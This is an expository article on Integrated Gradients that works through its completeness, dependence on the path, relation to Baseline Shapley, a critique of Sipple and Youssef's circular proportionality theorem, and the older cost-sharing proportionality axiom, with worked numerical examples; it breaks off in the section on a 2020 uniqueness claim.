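# Integrated Gradients and the proportionality property: when a ranking of input dimensions follows their influence on a model's output

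## How Integrated Gradients assigns a model's score to its inputs

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains a single output of a machine-learning model. It compares the model's output for the input being explained with its output for a reference input, and divides the difference among the numbers that make up the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in its standard form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). IG uses the same rule that the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 for sharing a joint cost among the parties who cause it, with the model's output in place of the cost.

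Analysts often rank pixels, words or sensor readings by the share of the model's score that Integrated Gradients assigns to each. Whether this ranking is sound depends on what the shares measure.

### Scores, baselines and attributions

Here, a model is a function F that takes a list of n numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns one number, the score. Each xᵢ is a dimension of the input (many papers say "feature"). An image classifier returns one number per class, so an analyst who wants to explain it picks one, usually the score of the top class. Sipple and Youssef (2022) worked with anomaly detectors in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*. One of their datasets comes from a ventilation unit that reports 12 readings, and the score runs from 0 for anomalous to 1 for normal.

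The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes by a tiny amount and every other dimension stays fixed. The gradient is the list of all n partial derivatives, which standard deep-learning software computes efficiently.

The reference input, written x′, is called the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that people assign blame to a cause by imagining it absent, and the baseline represents that absence. For the baseline, they suggest a black image for a vision model and an all-zero vector for a text model, while Sipple and Youssef use a normal observation. The choice of baseline can change the result a great deal. The difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the displacement of dimension i.

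An attribution is the number that an explanation method assigns to one dimension. An explanation function, a term from Sipple and Youssef, is a rule that takes a model, an input and possibly a baseline and returns one attribution per dimension. On its own this is a very permissive notion: a rule that returns 7 for every dimension of every input qualifies. (Sipple and Youssef also require attributions between 0 and 1. IG does not meet that requirement in general, since a dimension whose change lowers the score can get a negative attribution.)

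### Why the gradient at the input can mislead

The gradient at x works well as an explanation function for a linear model, because the partial derivatives are the model's coefficients and are the same everywhere. But the scores of deep networks tend to saturate, rising as the input moves away from the baseline and then flattening out. Where the score is flat, the partial derivatives can all be close to zero, even for the dimensions that raised it.

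Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-dimensional example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2, the score rises by 1. The whole increase is due to x, the only input, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had already checked how common this is in a real network in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). They took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and scaled the brightness of each one from black to full intensity while tracking the top score of an image classifier called Inception. For most of the photographs, the score had flattened by about 20% of full intensity. Inception labelled another picture "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, and most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it.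 To test whether those pixels were important in a way a human viewer would miss, the researchers blacked out those regions. The score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the pixels were not important to the label.

### The formula

IG replaces the gradient at one point with an average of gradients along a line:

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ( x′ + a(x − x′) ) da

The expression x′ + a(x − x′) is a point on the straight line from the baseline (a = 0) to the input (a = 1). At each point, the formula takes the partial derivative of F with respect to xᵢ. The integral over a from 0 to 1 is the average of these derivatives, since the interval has length 1. Multiplying this average by the displacement xᵢ − x′ᵢ converts it from a rate (score per unit of xᵢ) into an amount of score. The attributions of a temperature and an airflow can therefore be compared, because both are in units of F.

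In the saturated example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the displacement of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the score. A dimension with zero displacement always gets zero attribution, however steep F is in that direction.

In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are usually enough.

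Although IG addresses saturation, its ranking of pixels can depend heavily on a part of the line where the score hardly changes. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 2,500 ImageNet images by cutting the line where the score had covered 90% of its total rise and computing the attributions from each piece separately. For the Inception-v3 classifier, the cut came on average 28% of the way along. The remaining, nearly flat piece still produced attributions about 2.5 times as large in overall magnitude as those from the steep piece. By completeness, derived below, the flat piece's attributions add up to only 10% of the rise, so they must largely cancel in the sum. A ranking compares pixels individually, so this cancellation does not reduce the flat piece's effect on it.

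*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes IG as successful in computer vision, molecular modelling and language models, but reports poor results for large language models with a zero baseline. Near that baseline, the interpolated inputs are unlike anything in the training data, and the gradients are so large that they dominate the integral.

### Completeness, dummy and linearity

The attributions add up to the difference in score between input and baseline. This property is completeness, and it follows from the chain rule in a few lines, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out in roughly this form. Define a function of the single variable a by restricting F to the line:

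g(a) = F( x′ + a(x − x′) )

As a increases, dimension i moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The chain rule then gives the slope of g as a sum over dimensions:

g′(a) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ( x′ + a(x − x′) )

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). On the right, the integral of the i-th term is exactly IGᵢ. Hence

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x, x′) = F(x) − F(x′)

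The derivation requires F to have partial derivatives along the line, except at isolated points. Networks built from pieces like max(0, z) have kinks. The line usually crosses these kinks, which does no harm, but it can also run along one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), where the partial derivatives exist nowhere on the line, so IG has no value.

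Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that completeness gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign, so an attribution of −0.2 means that the dimension contributed 0.2 towards lowering the score. But completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions. If the score rises by 1.5 and there are three input dimensions, the attributions (1.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1.5) are both complete.

IG also satisfies two other properties, dummy and linearity. Dummy means that a dimension gets zero attribution if F does not depend on it. The partial derivative for that dimension is zero everywhere, so IG integrates zero. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's attributions. This holds because derivatives and integrals both preserve weighted sums.

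### A worked example

Take a model with three dimensions,

F = x₁²·x₂ + 0.5·x₃

with baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1). The score is 0 at the baseline and 1.5 at the input. Every displacement is 1, and the points on the line are (a, a, a). The partial derivatives are 2x₁x₂, x₁² and 0.5, and substituting a for each coordinate gives the following.

| Dimension | Partial derivative on the line | Attribution (its average from a = 0 to 1) | Partial derivative at the input |
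| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 2a² | 2/3 | 2 |
| x₂ | a² | 1/3 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.5 |

The attributions sum to 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.5, as completeness requires, and they rank the dimensions x₁, x₃, x₂. The gradient at the input ranks them x₁, x₂, x₃. The rankings differ because the product x₁²·x₂ gets steeper towards the input, not because of saturation. The gradient at the endpoint therefore overstates the product's contribution, and the three partial derivatives sum to 3.5 although the score rose by only 1.5.

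Any explanation function that satisfies dummy, completeness and linearity must agree with IG on x₃'s score and on the total for x₁ and x₂. By dummy, x₃ gets nothing from the term x₁²·x₂, and x₁ and x₂ get nothing from the term 0.5·x₃. Completeness and linearity then require x₃ to get exactly 1/2, and x₁ and x₂ to share exactly 1. IG splits that 1 into 2/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂ because it integrates along a straight line, and this split puts x₃ in the middle of the ranking.

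### Other paths, and Baseline Shapley

Nothing in the derivation of completeness required the line to be straight. Let γ(a) be any reasonably smooth path with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, and give dimension i the attribution

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ( γ(a) ) × γᵢ′(a) da

where γᵢ′(a) is the speed at which the path moves in dimension i. Explanation functions of this form are path methods, and IG is the one with the straight line. All of them satisfy completeness, by the gradient theorem of vector calculus, as Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, show in one step. A different path between the same endpoints can only move credit from some dimensions to others. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, add that it can do so only where dimensions interact. If F is a sum of separate functions of single dimensions, every path gives the same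 attributions.

The worked example has only one interaction, between x₁ and x₂, but changing the path can reverse the ranking. Suppose a path moves x₁ from 0 to 1 first, then x₂, then x₃. While x₁ moves, x₂ is still 0, so the product stays at 0 and x₁ receives an attribution of 0. When x₂ moves, x₁ is already at 1, so x₂ receives the full 1. The attributions are (0, 1, 1/2). A path that moves x₂ before x₁ gives (1, 0, 1/2).

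Neither order is better justified than the other, which suggests averaging over all of them. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls this average Baseline Shapley. It is a version of Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. The method starts with every dimension at its baseline value, switches the dimensions to their input values one at a time in a given order, and records how much F changes at each switch. A dimension's attribution is its average recorded change over all n! orders. In the worked example, the 1 goes to x₁ in the half of the orders where x₁ comes after x₂, and to x₂ in the rest. The resulting attributions are (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), a three-way tie.

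IG and Baseline Shapley are closely related, despite the different numbers they give here. Sundararajan and Najmi describe dividing each dimension's displacement into m equal steps and averaging the attributions over random orders of all the steps. With m = 1 this is Baseline Shapley. As m grows, a typical random order advances every dimension at nearly the same pace, so its path stays close to the straight line from the baseline to the input, and for a smooth F the average tends to IG. In the worked example, the attribution of x₁ is (4m − 1)/(6m), which equals 1/2 for one step, 7/12 for two, 0.65 for ten, and 2/3 in the limit.

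Sundararajan and colleagues compared the two methods on the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, x₁ is always the smaller value, so IG gives it the entire rise of 1. Averaging over the orders in which the dimensions can be switched from baseline to input gives 1/2 to each. They called a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective", and their case for IG was partly practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 dimensions, which can be switched in far too many orders to enumerate. Switching pixels one at a time also produces patchwork images that may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

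They also gave a mathematical argument, part of which was wrong. Their paper claimed that path methods are the only explanation functions that satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance (two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions). The claim relies on a theorem from cost sharing, where xᵢ is one party's demand, F is the total cost and the attributions are the parties' shares of the bill. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the theorem does not apply to models in general. In cost sharing, extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody's share is negative. A model's score can go down as well as up, so negative attributions must be allowed. Methods that use paths that double back on themselves then satisfy all four properties too, although the theorem's conclusion excludes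 them. The argument can be fixed by adding an axiom that no attribution may be negative when F never decreases on the way from baseline to input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since identified four separate sets of axioms and proved that IG is the only method that satisfies each set.

These results guarantee that IG accounts for the change in score along the line. Kavak and Wachinger point out that the results do not establish whether the line, or the baseline it starts from, was a good choice, and a ranking depends on both. Many users want a ranking from IG, and Sipple and Youssef proved that, under a particular definition of influence, IG gives larger attributions to dimensions with a stronger influence on the score. In the worked example, IG ranks x₁ first, x₃ second and x₂ last. Does that order follow the dimensions' influence on F?

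## The proportionality definition and the proof that Integrated Gradients meets it

Ranking dimensions by IG follows their influence on the output, as Sipple and Youssef define influence, for this model and every other model on which IG has a value. They define a dimension's influence as the quantity that IG computes, so ranking by influence and ranking by IG produce the same list. The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition, which depends on a particular path and a particular way of measuring change.

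### The two definitions

Sipple and Youssef set four requirements for an explanation function in anomaly detection. It should compare the anomaly with a normal observation, and its attributions should satisfy completeness, sensitivity and proportionality. Sensitivity means that a dimension gets zero attribution if it never affects the score and a non-zero attribution if it does.

The paper's path starts at the anomaly x, where the detector's score is near 0, and ends at the normal baseline x′, where it is near 1. This reverses the standard direction, which starts at the baseline. Under the paper's Definition 2, dimension u influences F more strongly than v does over a path P from x to x′ if F's average (or overall) rate of change along u exceeds that along v. Under Definition 3, an explanation function B is proportional on an observation x if Bᵤ(x, x′) > Bᵥ(x, x′) whenever u influences F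 more strongly than v does over a path from x to x′.

To turn "rate of change along u" into a formula, they take the straight line and write G(a) = F(x + a(x′ − x)) for the score at fraction a of the way along it. As in the derivation of completeness, the chain rule splits the slope of G into one term per dimension. They read each term as the instantaneous rate of change of F along that dimension, and integrate it to get the overall rate:

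IGᵤ(x, x′) = ∫₀¹ (x′ − x)ᵤ × ∂F/∂xᵤ( x + a(x′ − x) ) da

Since a covers an interval of length 1, the average rate and the overall rate are equal, so the two words are interchangeable in the definition. Under Definition 2, u therefore has a stronger influence than v on the straight line if IGᵤ(x, x′) > IGᵥ(x, x′). In the worked example, along the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), x₁ has the strongest influence, followed by x₃ and then x₂.

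### The proof

The paper's Theorem 2 states that IG satisfies Definition 3. The proof, in an appendix, goes as follows.

1. Take an anomaly x, a normal baseline x′, and two dimensions u and v such that u has the stronger influence over the straight line from x to x′. The goal is to show that Bᵤ > Bᵥ.
2. The explanation function B is IG, so Bᵤ = IGᵤ(x, x′) and Bᵥ = IGᵥ(x, x′).
3. By the restated Definition 2, u having the stronger influence means that IGᵤ(x, x′) > IGᵥ(x, x′).
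4. This "trivially implies", in Sipple and Youssef's words, that Bᵤ > Bᵥ.

With the definitions written out, the theorem is that if IGᵤ > IGᵥ, then IGᵤ > IGᵥ. The proof uses no fact about F except that the integrals exist, so it also holds for an untrained network with random weights. It uses no fact about IG either. If an explanation function scored each sensor by its alphabetical position, and influence were defined as alphabetical position, the same four steps would show that the function is proportional.

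Sipple and Youssef take the substantive step before the proof, when they identify "overall rate of change along u" with IG's integral. This is reasonable, because the chain rule splits the slope of G into one term per dimension. In a remark after the proof, they present the derivation as a "new insight into IG", namely that the blame IG assigns to a dimension is the detector's overall rate of change along that dimension on the way from the anomaly to the baseline. Read this way, the result is a sound interpretation of IG's numbers. Its novelty seems debatable, since Sarpong and Commey describe the Aumann–Shapley rule, which is IG under its older name, as a rule built from marginal rates along a path. The result can't be evidence that IG ranks dimensions better than some other method, but they use it that way when they recommend IG partly because it is proportional.

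A more substantive theorem would need a definition of influence that doesn't mention IG. Sarpong and Commey credit an earlier framework, Quantitative Input Influence, with keeping what counts as influence separate from how it is calculated. One could, for example, define a dimension's influence as the rise in the detector's score when that dimension alone moves from its anomalous value to its normal baseline value, and then ask for which models IG ranks the dimensions in the same order. For some models it doesn't, so a proof would have to assume something about F.

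### Order without amounts

Definition 3 compares attributions only with a "greater than" sign, so any strictly increasing function of IG has the property too. Cheng (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*, states more generally that a strictly increasing function leaves every pairwise comparison in a ranking unchanged.

Suppose IG assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three dimensions. The cubes of these numbers are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. They are in the same order, so cubed IG is proportional in the sense of Definition 3. But the cubes sum to 0.16 instead of 1, and the largest is now more than 15 times the smallest, where before it was 2.5 times. The word "proportionality" suggests that twice the influence should earn twice the attribution, and Definition 3 doesn't require this. (An older cost-sharing axiom of the same name does constrain the amounts.)

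Sipple and Youssef write that proportionality "enables ranking and thresholding of dimensions". It does enable ranking, and it supports a cutoff by count, such as keeping the top two dimensions, but it doesn't support a numerical threshold. A cutoff of 0.25 keeps two dimensions from the original list and none from the cubed list. A rule like "keep every dimension that accounts for a quarter of the rise in score" makes sense for IG because of completeness.

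Definition 3 applies to each observation separately. Cubing the attributions for Monday's anomaly and leaving Tuesday's unchanged would keep both explanations proportional. Proportionality therefore gives no reason to think that 0.3 on Monday means the same as 0.3 on Tuesday. If two dimensions have exactly equal influence, neither is stronger, so the definition allows any attributions for that pair.

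### Influence depends on the path

If F = x₁·x₂², the anomaly at (0, 0) scores 0 and the normal baseline at (1, 1) scores 1. On the straight line between them, both coordinates equal a, and the partial derivatives are a² for x₁ and 2a² for x₂. Their averages are 1/3 and 2/3, so x₂ has the stronger influence. This 1:2 split matches the exponents. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in general, when F is expanded around the start of the line as a sum of products of powers, IG divides each product among its variables in proportion to their exponents.

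Now suppose x₂ moves from 0 to 1 first, and then x₁ does. The score stays at 0 while x₂ moves, because x₁ is still 0, and rises to 1 when x₁ moves. Over this path, x₁ has an influence of 1 and x₂ has an influence of 0.

Sipple and Youssef accept paths like this one. Their Proposition 4 allows both the straight line and "city block" paths, which change one dimension at a time. They justify this with psychological experiments in which both kinds of distance fit people's judgements of how similar objects are, but that evidence has little bearing on how a detector responds to its inputs. On the city-block path that moves x₂ first, IG ranks the two dimensions in the wrong order, because x₁ is the stronger under Definition 2 but gets the smaller attribution. If x₁ moves first, the influences are 0 and 1, and IG ranks the dimensions correctly. A ventilation unit with 12 readings has 12! city-block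 paths, or about 479 million.

Definition 3 refers to "a path" without specifying which one. If it means every path, no explanation function can be proportional for this F, because one city-block path requires B₁ > B₂ and the other requires B₂ > B₁. The theorem is true only if the definition fixes the straight line in advance. But the same four-step proof shows that any other path method is proportional if the definition fixes that method's path instead.

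The problem disappears only for models without interactions. Cheng proves that if every attribution is independent of the path, whatever the endpoints, F must be a sum of separate functions of single dimensions. The dependence on the path comes from the mixed second derivative, which measures how fast the partial derivative for one dimension changes as another dimension moves. Cheng also shows that the difference between two paths' attributions for x₁ is the integral of the mixed derivative over the area between the paths. For x₁·x₂² the mixed derivative is 2x₂. Integrating it over the triangle between the diagonal and the path that moves x₂ first gives 2/3, the gap between x₁'s attributions of 1/3 and 1.

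*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists at least eight alternatives to the straight-line path. For example, Guided IG moves the dimensions with small gradients first, and Blur IG starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Proportionality is no basis for choosing between these methods, because each has the property on its own path.

The straight line needs a separate justification. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that it is the simplest path and that it preserves symmetry, meaning that two dimensions get equal attributions if swapping them never changes F and they have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline. A city-block path fails this test even on x₁·x₂, because it gives all the credit to whichever dimension moves last. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that IG is the only path method that passes, but Lundstrom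 and colleagues report that later work found others, all less simple. Some experimental evidence also supports the straight line. Kavak and Wachinger straightened curved paths produced by image-generating models, keeping the endpoints fixed. Across three datasets and two classifiers, the resulting attributions were as good as or better than the originals on the quality measures they used.

### Change per unit of input

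Sipple and Youssef use "rate of change along a dimension" to mean the change in F per unit of a, the fraction of the path covered. The phrase can also mean the change in F per unit of that dimension. Every dimension completes its displacement as a goes from 0 to 1, so a dimension with a large displacement moves faster, and its influence grows accordingly.

For F = 3x₁ + x₂, with displacements of 0.1 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, the slopes are 3 and 1 but the attributions are 0.3 and 1. IG ranks x₁ second, although x₁ has the stronger influence per unit of input. Under this reading of Definition 2, IG isn't proportional even for a linear model. The unequal displacements cause the mismatch, since F has no curvature or interactions.

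*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. The capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The second has the larger slope, so the next dollar should go into it. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the slopes local attribution and the contributions global attribution, and treat them as answers to different questions.

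A single list of attributions can't both reflect only the model's slopes and satisfy completeness. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) illustrates this with a model F that equals 3x₁ + x₂ over a region. The slopes are the same at (2, 2) and (4, 4), so a list that reflects only slopes must be identical at the two points. But F rises from 8 to 16 between them, and completeness with a fixed baseline requires the sum of the attributions to rise by 8.

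IG's way of measuring change has the advantage of not depending on units. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies the displacement by 1.8 and divides the slope by 1.8, which leaves the attribution unchanged. Slopes do depend on units, and comparing score per degree with score per litre of air isn't obviously meaningful. This objection to slopes is much weaker in Sipple and Youssef's setting, because they normalise every dimension and argue from this that equal displacements in any direction count equally. Slopes then show an engineer which normalised reading the detector is most sensitive to, while IG shows which readings account for the low score.

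### Negative attributions and the direction of the path

Definition 2 compares signed numbers, so it treats a dimension with an attribution of −0.6 as having a weaker influence than one with 0.1, although the first changes the score by six times as much. Analysts looking for large effects of either sign would sort by absolute value, and that ranking isn't proportional.

Reversing the path changes the sign of every attribution, and therefore reverses the order. Consider a detector

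F = 0.05 + 1.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 0.6x₃

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. The anomaly is (0, 0, 0) and the normal baseline is (1, 1, 1). Along the line between them the score rises steadily from 0.05 to 0.95, so the limits never apply. In Sipple and Youssef's direction, IG gives (1.4, 0.1, −0.6). The standard formula, which starts at the baseline, gives (−1.4, −0.1, 0.6). Anyone who sorts the standard list from largest to smallest will put x₃ at the top and x₁, the main cause of the low score, at the bottom. Explaining 1 − F instead of F restores the intended order.

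The example also shows that Sipple and Youssef's requirements conflict. They allow attributions only from 0 to 1, but IG gives 1.4 and −0.6. Rescaling doesn't solve the problem. If we add a fourth reading x₄ that F ignores, its IG attribution is 0. This is greater than −0.6, so x₄ has a stronger influence than x₃, and proportionality requires B₄ > B₃. Sensitivity requires B₄ = 0, so B₃ must be negative, and no explanation function can meet all of the requirements for this detector. The simplest fix is to allow attributions to be any real numbers, as Sundararajan and colleagues do.

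### Do Taylor methods lack the property?

Sipple and Youssef use proportionality to argue against first-order Taylor methods, which multiply the gradient at one point by the displacements. They reason that the anomaly and the baseline lie at opposite ends of the score's range, so the gradient at either point generally doesn't represent the path between them. They conclude that these methods satisfy neither sensitivity nor proportionality.

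This claim is generally right under Definition 3. In the worked example with three dimensions, the gradient at (1, 1, 1) ranks x₂ above x₃, while IG ranks x₃ above x₂. An exception is x₁·x₂², where the gradient at (1, 1) gives 1 and 2. That matches IG's order, although the two numbers sum to 3 and the score rises by only 1. But under this definition, lacking proportionality just means ranking some dimensions differently from IG. If influence were defined as the rate of change at the normal baseline, the Taylor method that uses the gradient there would be proportional instead of IG.

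The complaint about sensitivity is stronger because it doesn't judge other methods against IG. Where the score has saturated, the gradient can be zero even for a dimension that caused the entire rise. Deng and colleagues offer another independent test, which requires a method to give each variable the whole effect it has alone and to divide each interaction effect completely among the variables involved. A first-order expansion around the baseline fails because it ignores interactions. IG and Shapley values both pass, but they split the interaction x₁·x₂² differently (1/3 and 2/3 for IG, 1/2 each for Baseline Shapley), so methods that pass can still rank variables differently.

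The difference between a Taylor method and IG depends on how curved F is. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that for a smooth F, any method satisfying completeness, dummy and linearity gives the gradient times the displacement, plus the method's attribution for the remainder of the Taylor expansion. For IG, we can bound the difference directly. Let M be the greatest curvature of F on the line (the largest norm of its matrix of second derivatives), D the length of the line and dᵤ the displacement of dimension u. The first-order term at either endpoint differs from IGᵤ by at most M × D × |dᵤ| / 2. If the first-order terms for two dimensions differ by more than the sum of their bounds, both methods rank that pair the same way. When the anomaly is far from the baseline and F bends sharply between them, the bounds are large and guarantee little,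 so the worry about unrepresentative gradients is fair.

Deep Taylor Decomposition applies a first-order expansion to each layer of a network in turn. In their main text, Sipple and Youssef criticize it for approximating the gradient linearly, which does not guarantee proportionality. In their appendix, they reject it because it does not compare the anomaly with a chosen normal observation. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), which introduced the layered version, notes that the basic Taylor method also requires the user to choose a root point around which to expand.

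*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) shows that the method is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input if the root points in each layer don't vary with small changes to the layer's input. If they do vary, a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation. Sixt and Landgraf also found that many root points in a small network were outside the region where the linear expansion is valid. These are much better reasons to distrust Deep Taylor Decomposition than its lack of proportionality, because they don't depend on a comparison with IG.

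## The cost-sharing axiom also called proportionality

Sipple and Youssef's property concerns only the order of the attributions. An older axiom with the same name concerns their sizes, although it applies directly only to one simple kind of model. In the form that Sundararajan and Najmi give it, if F depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the input values. So if F(x) = G(x₁ + … + xₙ) for some function G of one variable, there has to be a number c such that

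attribution of xᵢ = c × xᵢ

for every dimension i. To keep the two properties apart, we can call this one cost-sharing proportionality and Sipple and Youssef's ordering proportionality.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain the axiom with an example about investors. Several people put money into a fund, and the payout depends only on the total. Someone who put in five times as much as someone else should then receive five times as much, no matter how the returns grow with the size of the fund. The principle doesn't cover contributions of different kinds, such as money from one partner and a patent from another, because the payout is then no longer a function of a single total.

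Sipple and Youssef note in a footnote that their property is a different one, but they credit the axiom to the wrong paper. The footnote cites *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the 2017 paper that introduced IG, and the axiom isn't among that paper's axioms. It is in Sundararajan and Najmi's 2020 paper, the entry just above it in their reference list. (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make a similar slip, giving the title of the 2020 paper with a citation to the 2017 one.)

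### From telephone bills to model explanations

The axiom comes from work on pricing. According to Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), Aumann–Shapley prices were first used to set telephone billing rates at Cornell University. Louis Billera and David Heath, who worked on that project, then looked for a justification that didn't rely on game theory. In *Allocation of Shared Costs* (1982), they proved that exactly one procedure has four desirable properties. Leonard Mirman and Yair Tauman independently reached a similar result the same year.

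Mirman, Samet and Tauman (1983), in *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices*, call the axiom consistency and illustrate it with cars. A factory makes red and blue cars that cost the same to produce, so the total cost depends only on the total number of cars. Consistency requires both colours to have the same price per car, equal to the price the factory would charge if it treated all its cars as one product. Since the prices must also cover the cost exactly, the price of each car is the average cost, and the bill for each colour is proportional to the number of cars of that colour. Cost-sharing proportionality is the same condition, stated for bills instead of unit prices.

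Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (1999), called the axiom "Average Cost Pricing for Homogeneous Goods". They showed that, among methods that are additive in the cost function and satisfy the dummy axiom, only the Aumann–Shapley rule satisfies both this axiom and scale invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi brought the axiom into machine learning in 2020 under the name proportionality.

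Economists have given up other axioms to keep this one. Mirman and colleagues consider the cost x₁ + x₂ + C, where C is a fixed cost and the factory makes one unit of each good. Consistency requires equal prices. But additivity, the cost-sharing counterpart of linearity, lets us split the cost into x₁ and x₂ + C, which puts all of C into the second good's price. Mirman and colleagues therefore keep consistency and weaken additivity. IG avoids this conflict because it divides only the change in score from the baseline, which cancels any constant in the score.

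### Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom

If F(x) = G(x₁ + … + xₙ), every partial derivative of F equals the slope of G at that sum. IG averages this slope along the line from a zero baseline to the input, so the average is the same for every dimension. IG then multiplies the average by xᵢ, the displacement from the baseline in dimension i, so the attributions are proportional to the inputs.

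This proof is short, but it isn't circular like the proof for ordering proportionality. The axiom is defined without reference to IG, and reasonable methods fail it. Sundararajan and Najmi's example is F = (x₁ + x₂)³, with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1). The score rises from 0 to 216. At a fraction a of the way from the baseline to the input, x₁ + x₂ = 6a, so both partial derivatives are 3 × (6a)² = 108a², which averages to 36 over the path. IG therefore gives 5 × 36 = 180 to x₁ and 1 × 36 = 36 to x₂, a ratio of 5 to 1.

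Baseline Shapley averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can change. If x₁ changes first, it raises the score from 0 to 125, and x₂ then adds 91. If x₂ changes first, it adds 1, and x₁ then adds 215. The averages are 170 for x₁ and 46 for x₂, a ratio of about 3.7 to 1. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both rank x₁ first, so an analyst who looks only at the ranking would see no difference.

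The sizes matter if someone can choose how to divide the total. Suppose the investor with $5 registers as five people with $1 each. There are now six identical investors, and Baseline Shapley gives 36 to each, so the five together receive 180 instead of 170. IG gives them 180 either way. Similarly, if a detector uses only a building's total power consumption, Baseline Shapley can assign a floor a different share of the score depending on whether that floor has one meter or five.

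The axiom also requires a single-path method to use a straight path, provided that the path never doubles back. Suppose G is flat except in a narrow band, such as totals between 3 and 3.01. The score then rises only while the path crosses that band, and the method divides the credit according to how fast each dimension is moving there. For the split at (5, 1) to be 5 to 1 wherever the band lies, x₁ must always move five times as fast as x₂, which happens only on the straight line. Cubed IG also fails the axiom, since its ratio at (5, 1) is 125 to 1, although it satisfies ordering proportionality.

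### Functions of a weighted sum

Most models that add up their inputs give them different weights first, and many people use IG with a baseline other than zero. The result extends to both cases. Let F(x) = G(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), and write s for the weighted sum at the input and s′ for the weighted sum at the baseline. The partial derivative for dimension i is wᵢ times the slope of G. Along the straight line, the weighted sum moves steadily from s′ to s, so the average slope of G is its total rise divided by the distance covered. Hence

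IGᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (G(s) − G(s′)) / (s − s′)

The last factor is the same for every dimension. If s = s′, the weighted sum doesn't change along the line, and this factor equals the slope of G at s.

Logistic regression has this form, with G the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose the weighted sum is 0 at the baseline and 3 at the input, and three dimensions contribute 2, 1.5 and −0.5 to the difference. The score rises from 0.5 to about 0.953, so the common factor is 0.453/3, or about 0.151, and the attributions are roughly 0.30, 0.23 and −0.08. The score is close to its maximum of 1 at this input, but this saturation can't change the order of the attributions because it shrinks them all by the same proportion.

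The common factor can also be negative or zero. If G decreases between s′ and s, the attributions rank in the reverse order of the weighted displacements. If G decreases and then returns to its starting value, as s² does between −1 and 1, every attribution is zero.

With a nonzero baseline, the attributions follow the inputs' displacements from the baseline, not the input values. For the cube of x₁ + x₂ with input (5, 1) and baseline (1, 1), the score rises from 8 to 216, and IG attributes all 208 to x₁ because x₂ equals its baseline value. Sipple and Youssef's footnote is correct on this point, since it refers to the components of the distance between the baseline and the observation.

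### The uniqueness claim of 2020

Sundararajan and Najmi claimed that IG is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, cost-sharing proportionality and affine scale invariance, apart from some minor technical conditions. (In their matching claim for Baseline Shapley, an axiom called demand monotonicity takes the place of proportionality.)

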